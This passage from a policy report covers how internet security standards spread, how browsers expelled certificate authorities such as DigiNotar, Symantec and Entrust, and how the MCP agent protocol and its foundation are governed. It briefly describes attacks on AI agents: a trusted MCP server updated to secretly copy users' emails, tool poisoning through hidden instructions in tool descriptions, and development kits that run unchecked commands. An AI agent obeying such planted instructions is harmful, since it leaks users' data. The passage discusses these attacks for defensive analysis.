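HTTPS got all these kinds of help within about three years. Before that, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, websites used it mainly for payments, because the card industry required it. Certificates cost money, and even experts found them hard to install. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, cut the cost in December 2015 when it began offering the public free certificates, with software that installs and renews them. The US government raised the share of websites using HTTPS by telling its agencies to support it on all federal websites by the end of 2016. Chrome added a penalty by labelling some unencrypted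 pages "Not secure" in 2017 and all of them in 2018. HTTPS's share of page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The measures overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

HTTPS doesn't fit the model perfectly. A website that encrypts its traffic protects its visitors whether or not other sites do the same, but the penalty for not encrypting depends on how many sites do. If half of all pages triggered a warning, people would learn to ignore it, but a browser can use a much blunter warning when few pages trigger it. Thompson and colleagues make this point in explaining their plan for Chrome 154, due in October 2026, to ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one such warning a week.

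Most of Chrome's remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as those of home routers. Many routers share the same address, so no authority can certify who owns it, and free certificates never made encryption cheaper for these addresses.

#### Why the other three spread more slowly

IPv6 has spread gradually, probably because its cost varies so much between firms. APNIC explains that older internet providers had already invested in IPv4 equipment and wanted a full return on it, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio could save money by building on IPv6 from the start. The two systems also can't communicate directly, so a firm that adopts IPv6 usually has to keep supporting IPv4. But staying with IPv4 has become more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* reports that Amazon's cloud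 business began charging $0.005 an hour for each IPv4 address in 2024, or about $44 a year.

DNSSEC has barely spread, despite free tools and mandates. *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (Lewis, 2024) finds that the economics remain unfavourable even with free software and payments from registries. In the model, if the benefit is 8 times the share of firms that have adopted and the cost is 10, the cost exceeds the benefit even when everyone else has adopted. A faulty signature can make a website unreachable, and HTTPS already catches many of the forgeries that DNSSEC would. In 2023 APNIC Labs noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not sign their main domain names, and concluded that they saw more cost and risk than benefit. About 3% of the lookups it studied were for signed names, and about 30% of users had their answers checked, so DNSSEC protected only about 1% of lookups.

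The mandates also applied at the wrong level. *To DNSSEC or Not to DNSSEC* (Huston, 2023) mentions a US government directive and a requirement for generic domain endings. By 2023, about 92% of all endings had signed their own records. But the mandates did not require a hotel with a .com address to sign its name, and only 4.3% of .com names were signed. Under the Dutch ending, .nl, about 60% were signed, which APNIC Labs attributes to incentives, some of them financial.

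Several national registries have since automated signing. The registries for .com and other generic endings need ICANN's approval before they can do the same, according to APNIC, and .com alone accounts for 42% of all domain names. ICANN's power to enforce its rules is therefore delaying a security improvement. The IETF has published guidelines on automation that should make approval easier.

With RPKI, signing has spread faster than checking. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reports that signed statements first covered most IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes how China's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026 because its national registry published statements for the country's main internet providers. Signing carries little risk, but a network that rejects invalid routes can cut its customers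 off from a legitimate service whose operator made a mistake in its signed statements.

Although few networks check routes, those checks have a large effect because a handful of large networks carry much of the traffic. Kentik, which measures internet traffic, finds that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet because many of the major networks reject them.

### How a browser decides which websites to trust

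A firm can adopt a standard and then break it, so adoption alone is not enough. The internet's best-developed punishment for this is removing a certificate authority from browsers' lists of trusted authorities.

When a traveller opens a hotel's website, her browser checks that the site's certificate names the right domain and carries an authority's signature. It then follows a chain of signatures, usually through an intermediate certificate, to a certificate on its own list, called the root store. If the chain doesn't reach one, the browser shows a warning.

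Any certificate authority on a company's trusted list can normally vouch for any website, so one careless authority endangers everyone. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) finds that each company with a list sets its own rules for adding and removing authorities, and that ethics, politics and business all influence those rules.

#### DigiNotar

In June 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011) reports what the security firm Fox-IT found. A single username and a weak password gave access to all the certificate servers. The attackers issued 531 false certificates, including some for Google, Facebook and the CIA. In August about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, connected to Google under one of these certificates. Whoever held it could have read those users' email.

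DigiNotar found 128 of the false certificates on 19 July and revoked them, but didn't tell Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The attack became public only in late August, after an Iranian user posted on a Google forum that Chrome had warned him about a certificate. Chrome had a built-in record of which keys to expect for Google's own sites, a protection that most other websites lacked.

Mozilla permanently removed DigiNotar within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons: DigiNotar had not reported the problem, nobody could tell how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Comodo, another authority, had also issued false certificates after a break-in that year, but it reported them immediately and Mozilla did not remove it. This difference in treatment gave other authorities a reason to report their own failures.

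The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for its online services. It asked Mozilla to exempt these certificates, which its security team believed were safe, and Mozilla agreed. The government changed its mind later that week because of an audit, and Mozilla ended the exemption. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

#### Public certificate logs

The certificate authority DigiNotar could hide its false certificates for weeks because outsiders couldn't see what it had issued. *F-PKI* (2021) recounts that Google created Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, after incidents in the certificate system. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs. Each log adds entries only at the end, in a way that exposes any later change, and returns a signed timestamp. Chrome has required these timestamps on all new certificates since 2018, so an authority can't use a secretly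 issued certificate against Chrome's users.

Anyone can search the logs. A hotel can look for certificates in its own name that it never requested, and a researcher can look for patterns across all the certificates an authority has issued. But the logs don't prevent attacks. APNIC's *DNS-OARC 30* (2019) describes them as ineffective at catching hijacked domain names in real time, and an attacker may need only a few hours.

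#### Symantec

Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, was the first major company that the logs exposed. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, and made Symantec log every certificate it issued from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, found other suspicious certificates in the logs and posted them on a public Mozilla mailing list. The investigation that followed showed that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known of security weaknesses at those organisations for some time, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). HTML Goodies' *Google Chrome to Distrust Symantec-Issued Web Certificates* (2017) puts the total at more than 30,000 improper certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127.

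So many websites used Symantec's certificates that removing them overnight would have caused browser warnings across the web. Google instead published a timetable. Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Symantec's old systems after 1 December 2017, drop the oldest ones in April 2018, and drop the rest that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* says the removal resulted from agreement among browser makers.

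#### Entrust

In 2024, Entrust lost its place among the certificate authorities that Chrome trusts, though there had been no break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome's policy is that an authority's value to users must exceed the risk of keeping it, and Google decided that Entrust's no longer did. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blames a misreading of the industry's rules and maintains that the further errors it made while correcting this had nothing to do with security. Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024), written just before the announcement, describes persistent problems going back to 2020 and trouble with Mozilla too.

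By then the logs had made a gentler punishment possible. Chrome blocked only Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 and accepted older ones until they expired. Chrome judged the date by the logs' timestamps, so Entrust could not evade the cut-off by backdating certificates. Entrust's customers had more than four months before the cut-off to choose another authority. In 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a rival.

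### What made expulsion work

Browser makers could expel these companies because a certificate authority needs the browsers far more than the browsers need any one authority. Few websites will buy a certificate that triggers a warning in Chrome. A website can also replace its certificate quickly, often for free, so expelling an authority causes little disruption for the browser's users. Public evidence made the decisions hard to dismiss as arbitrary, and phased cut-offs spared most of the websites that had done nothing wrong.

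It also mattered that browser makers acted together. If only one browser had rejected Symantec's certificates, its users might have switched to another that still opened their bank's website without a warning. Symantec's size still delayed its removal, which took 21 months from Ayer's post, whereas Mozilla removed DigiNotar within days.

The danger is that a few companies decide alone. A reader of Mozilla's 2011 announcement objected that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner and harmed innocent DigiNotar customers. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that anyone who disagreed could use a different browser. That answer is less convincing for Chrome today, because Chrome has roughly two-thirds of the browser market and websites can't choose which browser their visitors use.

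Chrome's power now extends well beyond browsing. In February 2025 it announced that any root certificate on its list must serve websites only. Ristić (2025), in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, explains that authorities therefore could not use those roots for anything else, anywhere. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) gives the rule as its reason for dropping certificates that programs use to identify themselves to servers, but adds that private authorities often serve this purpose better. DigiCert's *CA/Browser Forum 11-20-2025* (2025) calls Google's decision unilateral and reports that every public authority complied. DigiCert has an interest in the matter because it sells an alternative.

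In July 2026 Chrome told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish certificate authority, that it was breaking the same rule, and set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional chose to withdraw the root, according to the incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker (2026). Its breach concerned how it organised its certificates, whereas DigiNotar had endangered hundreds of thousands of people.

Google also runs a certificate authority, so it sets the terms for its competitors. Neither the Symantec case nor the Entrust case gives good reason to think Google acted to win those companies' customers, and other browser makers had similar concerns. But if Google had done so, no independent body could have overruled it.

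### MCP's security record

Agent protocols have no equivalent of the root store yet, and their early security record suggests they would benefit from one. In a test of MCP servers that restrict access, 96.6% had client-registration flaws, some of which let attackers intercept the codes that grant access. Because the test left out servers that don't restrict access, it doesn't give a rate for MCP as a whole.

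Bucknall and colleagues also describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark. Its publisher built trust over 15 versions, then added a line of code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, relied on its community for moderation. It deferred source-code scanning to a later version, along with defences against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the agent.

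In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits run commands without checking them. When an application starts an MCP server on the user's own computer, the kit takes a command from a settings file and passes it to the operating system, so an attacker who can alter that file can run any program. One proposed remedy was to launch only verified servers with a published description. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings file being trustworthy, and that application developers are responsible for protecting it.

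Anthropic's division of responsibility is reasonable for a careful developer, but everyone who builds with the kits inherits the behaviour, including developers who have never heard of the problem. The remedy would also have stopped every existing server of this type from launching until its author published the description, and each new server makes that change harder. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, as they were when websites first adopted unencrypted HTTP, though they don't claim to have measured one.

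### Who could play the browser's part?

Bucknall and colleagues propose measures like those that helped HTTPS spread. Free, automatic scanning and certification would lower the cost of securing a server. Development kits would, by default, show a warning when an agent connects to an unverified server, which would penalise operators that don't take part. Governments and large companies could increase the share of certified servers by requiring certification for critical ones. These measures all depend on a definition of a secure server, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the specification still lacks many of the necessary features.

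Certifying a server is harder than certifying a website's key. A website's certificate confirms only that a key belongs to a domain name. Certifying that a server is safe requires a judgement, which can change with the next update. For example, a scan of the Postmark server's first 15 versions could have found nothing wrong.

A log of software versions would help with this. Publishers would record a fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if the software does, and agents would refuse any version missing from the log. Agents that handle sensitive data could also wait until someone had reviewed a new version. The log can't cover servers that run on their operators' own machines, because outsiders can't see which code is running. Testers would have to probe those servers from outside, as in the test of the cancellation message.

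Several kinds of organisation could enforce such rules.

| Candidate | What it could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent apps such as ChatGPT | Access to their users' agents | Their makers may compete with the services they judge |
| Registries and marketplaces | A listing | Agents can still connect to unlisted servers |
| Payment networks | Payment | They act only when money moves, after agents may have shared private data |
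| Cloud companies | Computing power | They would lose a paying customer |
| Governments and large buyers | Contracts | They influence only suppliers that want their business |

Agent apps play a role most like a browser's, since they sit between the user and the server and can refuse a connection. If the main apps refused to connect to a hotel, it would lose bookings, much as a certificate authority loses customers when Chrome rejects its certificates.

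But many services, unlike certificate authorities, are hard to replace. If the traveller's app refused her bank or the only airline that flies her route, she would probably blame the app and switch to another. Expulsion would work better against suppliers that airlines and hotels can replace, such as the companies that certify or host their servers. If an airline's certifier were expelled, the airline could switch to one in good standing and keep its passengers.

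Warnings also need to change, because an agent may make dozens of connections while its user is doing something else. If the app interrupted her for each unverified server, she would soon approve them all without reading the warnings. A more workable default would let agents read public information from unverified servers but not send them payments or personal data.

RPKI's history suggests that servers could get certified quickly while few agents checked their certificates, because getting certified is safer than refusing to deal with uncertified servers. It also suggests that a handful of large apps could contain much of the harm by checking, even if thousands of small developers never did. Self-hosted agents running software such as OpenClaw would remain outside the scheme, and their users would have to protect themselves.

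### Who pays for agent infrastructure?

Someone has to fund the scanning, the logs and the staff who investigate breaches. Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private firms have good reason to build most of what agents need. People are more willing to use agents they can control, so developers benefit from offering spending limits, previews of an agent's actions and ways to undo them. Websites want to block malicious agents without turning away paying customers. Developers also benefit from common protocols because they make agents more useful.

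Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, concedes that this reasoning is weaker for systemic risks. Few customers choose an agent because it makes the whole ecosystem more stable, so companies gain less from funding shared monitoring or emergency pauses. The same pattern appeared in finance, where US regulators standardised circuit breakers only after the 1987 stock market crash, and the council that monitors risks across the US financial system was created after the 2008 financial crisis. Chan also warns that private infrastructure could be insecure, favour some companies' agents or lock users in.

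He thinks the only gap that clearly requires governments is access to their systems for verifying official IDs. He would have governments monitor the other gaps and, if evidence of failure emerges, bring companies together or regulate.

Chan cites HTTPS as an example of private firms improving security, and he is partly right. Browser makers created the warnings about insecure sites, and companies and charities fund Let's Encrypt. He also credits better processors, which made encryption faster. But free certificates arrived 15 years after the standard, and a government mandate helped HTTPS spread. DNSSEC is a less encouraging precedent, because the largest companies could easily afford it but decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

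The incentives look different for each piece of infrastructure. The deployer of the traveller's agent will pay for a spending limit, because the traveller might switch to another agent if there isn't one. The hotel has much less reason to pay for forwarding her cancellation to the transport service, since the driver who benefits isn't its customer. A subsidy like the Dutch one for DNSSEC could change that, as could making the hotel liable for the driver's lost fares. A version log would benefit every agent app, including those that contributed nothing, so each company would prefer the others to fund it. The most obvious solution is a non-profit with many sponsors, like Let's Encrypt.

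MCP's record provides some of the evidence that Chan says governments should look for. Its developers released and promoted the protocol before they had settled basic protections, and the registry listed servers before it could scan them. This suggests that private builders put growth ahead of security, but it doesn't show that governments would have built anything better. Chan warns that governments may lack the technical skill, and that people may avoid state-built systems for fear of surveillance.

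The evidence is strong enough to justify bringing companies together to fund a shared log and scanning service, and adopting purchasing rules like the 2016 HTTPS mandate. A government can require its own agencies' AI agents to connect only to verified servers, and it can do this without building infrastructure or passing a law that binds private firms. Suppliers that want its business would then have a reason to get certified before most of their other customers ask them to.

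## Keeping a standards body independent of its largest members

When a government requires its suppliers to follow a standard, it gives power to whoever controls the standard's text. Large firms provide much of the expertise and money behind technical standards, so they will always have some influence. The danger is that this influence turns into control, known as capture.

### Four routes to control

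Suppose a large booking platform wants the cancellation standard to allow ten minutes instead of one. It could try to control the group in four ways.

The platform could pay people to take part full time. Its engineers would join every call and write most of the drafts, while a small hotel couldn't spare anyone for a day. An outsider can detect this by counting how many drafts the largest employers' staff write and how many chair positions they hold.

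If the standards body sells votes along with membership, the platform could buy seats. The body's charter and fee schedule will show whether members who pay more get more votes, and whether a newcomer can still buy the top tier.

The platform's staff could also hold conflicting roles. If the same engineer leads the cancellation project and chairs the committee that reviews it, the review isn't independent. Comparing the list of project leads with the list of committee chairs is enough to find such conflicts.

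Finally, the platform could control the software that most travellers' agents run. If that software already allows ten minutes, few services will follow a standard that allows only one. A sign of this is that the main products contain a feature before the group has approved it.

These signs justify a closer look but don't prove capture. A large firm's engineers may know the most, and testing a design in real products usually improves it.

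### How the IETF chooses and removes its leaders

The IETF has no members, so it cannot sell seats. A Nominating Committee fills its senior posts, including those on the IESG, which approves standards, and the Internet Architecture Board. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the committee's ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers and serve for a year. Volunteers can qualify by attending three of the last five IETF meetings. Most of the leaders the committee chooses serve two-year terms.

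A random draw makes a takeover hard to plan. A company that employs 30% of a large pool of volunteers can expect three of the ten places, and its chance of getting six or more is about 5%. The IETF's rules remove that chance by allowing no more than two of the ten to have the same main employer. In an ordinary election, a company with 30% of the votes could win every seat if the other voters were divided.

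Participants can also remove a leader early. Twenty people who meet the attendance rule can trigger a second randomly drawn committee by signing a petition, and that committee can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority. The threshold is high, so the procedure is probably more useful as a deterrent than as a routine way to settle disputes.

These rules protect the senior posts better than they protect the drafting. Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of drafts between 2010 and 2019. But most volunteer projects depend on a busy minority, and these contributors may not have worked for the same few companies. More direct evidence of corporate influence is that some technology companies pay staff to contribute full time, and that contributors from a handful of companies proposed many key protocols. Critics call this corporate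 capture, because the IETF treats contributors as individuals regardless of who pays them.

Corinne Cath, an anthropologist who has studied the IETF, describes its confrontational working practices as a cultural barrier that keeps out non-profit organisations. A privacy group's only delegate may face a room of engineers who have known each other for years and criticise proposals bluntly. The delegate has every right to speak but may not come back. The random draw can't correct for this, because the pool contains only people who kept attending.

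### Copy protection in web browsers

In 2017 the W3C approved Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for browsers to play copy-protected films. EME connects a web page to a separate program, usually a proprietary one, that decrypts the video. Before EME, viewers had to install a plug-in.

Two of the signs of capture appeared early. According to Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"*, staff of Google, Microsoft and Netflix edited the EME specification, and every major browser supported it by 2016, a year before the W3C approved it.

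#### The objections

The main dispute was about the law surrounding copy protection. In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing copy protection, even for purposes that are otherwise legal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), then a W3C member, described three consequences in its EFF appeal of July 2017:

- Companies could use the law to silence researchers who found security flaws in the decryption software.
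- Software could not legally scan protected films for flashing lights and warn viewers with epilepsy.
- New companies could not offer players with features that established firms disliked, because they would need a licence for the decryption program.

InfoQ (2017) reports that EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C members signed a binding promise not to use these laws against such people.

#### The defence

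Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and was the W3C's director at the time, defended EME in the W3C's *On EME in HTML5* by arguing that the W3C "does not have any power to forbid anything". If it refused, browser makers would develop EME elsewhere, or film companies would move viewers to apps that can collect more data about them. A browser can at least confine the decryption program and limit the information it can get. Berners-Lee conceded that the standard doesn't require browsers to do this, and that an earlier attempt to make progress conditional on protection for researchers had failed, partly because EME gave the W3C too little leverage.

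#### The vote

Berners-Lee approved EME in July 2017, overruling some of the objections. EFF needed requests from more than 5% of members to force a vote, and it got them (Mercier, 2017). In September, 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained (W3C, 2017). The W3C had more than 400 members, so over half didn't vote and roughly a quarter voted in favour. Members voted only on whether to uphold Berners-Lee's decision, although EFF had wanted a vote on the covenant itself. EFF resigned on the day the W3C published the standard.

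Discussions among members' representatives were confidential, and Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* (2017) criticised the vote as secret. It also noted that the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade group, had joined the W3C fairly recently. In W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, its chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, wrote that the debate was one of the most divisive in the W3C's history, but that the process had worked. He credited the critics with improving the specification's security, privacy and accessibility.

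The W3C followed its procedures, and the opponents lost the vote. By then the companies that wanted EME had already put it into their browsers, so the members were deciding little more than whether to endorse it. Berners-Lee was probably right that a refusal in 2017 would not have stopped copy protection. But the W3C could have withheld its patent pool, staff support and moral authority, all listed in EFF's resignation letter (reprinted by P2P Foundation). These would have been worth more to the companies in 2013, before most browsers had adopted EME.

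Developers of agent protocols could face a similar choice. Researchers may need legal protection to test whether a hotel's agent really stops work after it replies "cancelled". If a standards group wants its members to promise not to sue these researchers, it should put that promise in its charter before the companies behind the largest agent apps release their own versions.

### Who controls MCP?

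MCP has two layers of governance. The AAIF manages the budget and decides which projects to host, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Bucknall and colleagues (October 2026) analysed both layers and compared the AAIF with two other Linux Foundation bodies, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation. The CNCF hosts Kubernetes, software for running large applications across many computers, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a toolkit for building AI models.

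#### Seats at the foundation

All three bodies sell membership in tiers, but they distribute seats differently.

| Seats | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board: platinum members | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Board: gold members | 1 for the whole tier | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Board: silver members | None | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
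| Board: others | None | 2 chairs of technical bodies and 2 elected developers | 1 for associate members and 1 for the technical council |
| Main technical body | 1 per platinum member | 6 chosen by the board, 2 by companies that use the software, 1 by project maintainers and 2 by existing members | 1 per platinum member, 1 per 3 gold members and 1 for each eligible project |

The charter of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) also caps platinum membership at eight. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the launch. The AAIF lists the platinum fee as $350,000 for existing Linux Foundation members and marks the tier "Not Available". Another company can pay $200,000 for gold membership and compete for one shared board seat. Universities and non-profits can join free as associates but get no vote. The eight platinum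 companies therefore hold eight of the nine board seats and every technical seat, although the AAIF had 305 members by October 2026.

For the first three years, platinum members that have contributed projects can also veto changes to the charter, new rules, additional projects and any increase in the cap. Bucknall and colleagues interpret this as giving Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each a veto.

Other Linux Foundation funds appear to have no equivalent of the AAIF's cap or veto period, though some have related arrangements. FINOS (2024), which supports open-source software in finance, set an initial limit of 22 representatives on its board. LF Networking's *Technical Steering Committee* describes a project whose founding participants held every technical vote for up to 24 months. Giving founders temporary control is therefore not unusual, but the AAIF's cap is much tighter than FINOS's and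 its veto period lasts longer.

#### Maintainers for life

Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say over MCP. They hold the role for life and can veto any decision. They also appoint and remove the core maintainers, a small group that votes on changes to the specification.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that only these two people can decide to make the leaders of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) more accountable. The project's current published rules spread that power slightly more widely. Only the leads can propose an amendment, but it also needs the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that MCP belongs to. However, the leads can replace the core maintainers whose votes they need.

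The rules allow removal for misconduct or long inactivity, but contributors can't vote out a lead whose decisions they dislike. PyTorch also has a lead with final authority, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Kubernetes has a seven-member steering committee instead of such a lead, and its active contributors elect the members for two-year terms.

MCP's seats belong to individuals, not companies, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat. The Model Context Protocol governance proposal lists preventing capture by a single organisation as one reason for this rule. Yet when Bucknall and colleagues examined MCP's leadership, every leader worked for one of the eight platinum companies. The rule has the same weakness as the IETF's practice of treating participants as individuals, which is that their employers still pay their salaries.

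The two layers also share people. An MCP lead maintainer chairs the AAIF's technical committee, and a core maintainer is its co-chair. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a core maintainer and sits on both the committee and the board. The committee reviews new projects, so the developers of a rival to MCP would have to present it to a group led by MCP maintainers.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) contributor rules include one useful rule on conflicts of interest. A core maintainer can't settle a dispute inside a working group if they share an employer with either side. Bucknall and colleagues found no general conflict-of-interest policy in the AAIF's charter.

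Proposing a change has also become somewhat harder. In July 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited anyone to submit a formal proposal as a public post on GitHub, where developers share the code. Now only approved project members can submit edits to the specification directly. Becoming a member takes two to three months of contributions and the support of existing members. Newcomers can still report problems and join discussions. The restriction may simply help the maintainers handle a growing number of proposals.

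Bucknall and colleagues worry that the leaders could favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors, or refuse a security measure that their employers dislike, and that the wider community would have no formal way to stop them. They do not allege that anyone has abused these powers.

### The case for concentrated control

The AAIF describes itself as neutral. Nalley (2026), who works for AWS and chairs the AAIF's board, writes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that its purpose is to keep important AI technologies out of the proprietary control of a few companies. He points out that anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, that members of every tier can join its working groups, and that the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic developed an MCP extension together. Manik Surtani, the AAIF's chief technology officer, goes further and promises "no single company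 controlling the outcome" (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

That promise is accurate in that no single company has a majority of the votes. But eight large technology companies together do, and during the veto period any one of three can block a change to the foundation's structure. If all eight wanted the same thing, a small hotel chain would have little reason to consider them more neutral than one large technology company.

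A better argument for keeping the group small is that a protocol needs a consistent design. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contributor proposal, MCP's maintainers limit the number of core maintainers for this reason. They removed sessions from MCP in 2026, while the IETF's much larger agentproto meeting could not agree on the scope of a new session protocol. A large committee might never have made MCP's change.

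Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that central control could also speed up security fixes, but the evidence for this is weaker. MCP's developers took eight months to replace their error-prone registration method, even though a few people could have ordered the change at any time. Leaders who can act quickly don't always do so, though a larger group might have taken even longer.

Bucknall and colleagues found no end date for any of these arrangements except the AAIF's three-year veto period, although some defenders might accept concentrated control while MCP is growing fast and expect it to loosen later.

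### Can dissatisfied users leave?

MCP's code and specification are open source, so anyone can copy them and develop a separate version, called a fork. If forking were easy, MCP's leaders would have to keep users satisfied, and formal rules for removing those leaders would matter less.

The obstacle is the same network effect that slows the adoption of new standards. Take the simple adoption model used for HTTPS, with a benefit of 20 times the share of users and a cost of 10, this time for moving to a fork. If a share *s* has already moved and the two versions can't communicate, moving pays when

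20*s* − 10 > 20(1 − *s*), or *s* > 75%.

A user would gain by moving only after three-quarters of users had already moved. A fork could avoid this problem by staying compatible with MCP, but it would then have to keep any rule that affects how the two communicate. A hotel that objected to MCP's rules on who may connect would still have to follow them to reach MCP's users.

Forks sometimes succeed. In late 2014, leading developers of Node.js, a popular system for running web software, launched a copy called io.js because they were unhappy with how the company Joyent managed the original. The two merged the following year under a new foundation with more open governance. In 2004, staff of Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up a rival to the W3C's work on HTML, the language of web pages. By 2019, the W3C had agreed to leave the main HTML standard to these companies and the other browser makers.

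In both cases, the people who left wrote the software or controlled the products that used it. With MCP, many such people work for the eight platinum companies. Bucknall and colleagues think competing directly with MCP is probably infeasible, partly because the companies that might fund a rival already support MCP through the AAIF. They also object that the argument considers only contributors' interests. People who are affected by MCP but have never used it, such as the driver waiting at Lisbon airport, can't leave it.

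### Three kinds of legitimacy

A standards body's openness does not determine the quality of its standards. Bucknall and colleagues separate the two using three terms from research on the European Union. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people a decision affects can influence it. Throughput legitimacy concerns the decision-making process, including whether it is transparent and whether leaders are accountable for their decisions. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results serve people's interests. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf introduced the input and output terms, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput.

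The IETF does well on throughput legitimacy because participants can follow the arguments and remove the leaders. Its input legitimacy is weaker, even though anyone can join, because taking part requires time, money and a tolerance for blunt criticism. With EME, the W3C could claim output legitimacy for the people who wanted to watch films safely in a browser, but not for the researchers who risked being sued. Its throughput legitimacy was weaker because discussions were confidential and there was no vote on the covenant.

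MCP accepts contributions from outsiders, but the AAIF reserves nearly all its votes for the companies in its top tier. Throughput is also mixed, because the code and many discussions are public but the community can't remove the leaders. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess MCP's output. MCP's rapid adoption is evidence that developers find it useful, but it is weak evidence of how MCP affects people like the driver.

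MCP can't be defended by its results alone, because outsiders can't judge them quickly. Security flaws may take years to appear, and by then thousands of services may depend on the design. Schmidt also argues that a poor process can undermine confidence in good results. Suppose MCP's leaders decided that agents could connect only to servers certified by the leaders' own employers. That rule might be the safest choice available, but a hotel that failed certification would have no good way to tell whether safety or profit had motivated the rule.

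### A checklist for independence

| Question | IETF | AAIF and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company buy a vote? | No, because there is no paid membership | Yes, but the top tier is full |
| Do a few employers dominate? | To some extent, since staff of a handful of companies proposed many key protocols | Yes, since staff of eight companies hold all of MCP's leadership posts |
| Do the same people hold several offices? | The IETF chair sits on both the IESG and the Architecture Board | Three of MCP's leaders also sit on the AAIF's technical committee, and one of them is on its board |
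| Can participants remove a leader over a bad decision? | Yes, through a petition and a randomly drawn committee | No, not an MCP lead maintainer |
| Do leaders' terms end? | Yes, usually after two years | No, MCP's leads serve for life |
| Who can change the rules? | Anyone can propose a change, which needs rough consensus | Only the leads can propose changes at MCP, and three companies can veto changes at the AAIF |
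| Can outsiders follow decisions? | Mostly, through public mailing lists and minutes | Partly, through recorded committee meetings and published notes |
| Do the leaders' employers make the main products? | Some do | Yes, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |

The lack of a way to remove MCP's lead maintainers is the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. The leads could propose PyTorch's rule at any time, and the core maintainers could vote on it after a five-day comment period. Giving silver and associate members seats on the AAIF's board would be harder, because Anthropic, Block and OpenAI could each veto it until the three-year period ends.

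## Holding the governing body to account

Developers who dislike MCP's leaders can at least copy the specification and try to attract users to their own version. Copying a list of names achieves much less, because a name is useful only if everyone looks it up in the same list.

### Why one list gives its keeper power

If one list assigned the Lisbon hotel's domain name to the hotel and another assigned it to a fraudster, the traveller's payment would go to whichever one her computer's list named. Network operators avoid this by relying on the same root list of endings, such as .com. The organisation that runs each ending keeps the list of who holds the names under it. No law makes operators use the common root list, but an operator that switched to a different one could cut its customers off from websites that everyone else can reach. Whoever edits the root list can therefore add or remove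 an ending worldwide without controlling any of the computers that use it.

This power became visible in January 1998. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California who had managed the internet's names and numbers for years, emailed eight of the twelve organisations that ran the root servers, the computers that answer queries from the root list. He asked them to copy the list from his machine instead of the official one. One email from a respected engineer was enough to get all eight to do it. Postel hadn't altered the list, and he reversed the change after a White House adviser objected.

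Registries of AI agents could gain similar power in two ways. A registry that issues identities must ensure that no two agents share one, so it works like a list of domain names. A directory that helps the traveller's agent find hotels doesn't need to be unique, since ten directories could list the same hotel. But if most agents search only one directory, a hotel missing from it loses bookings.

### From a US contract to the Empowered Community

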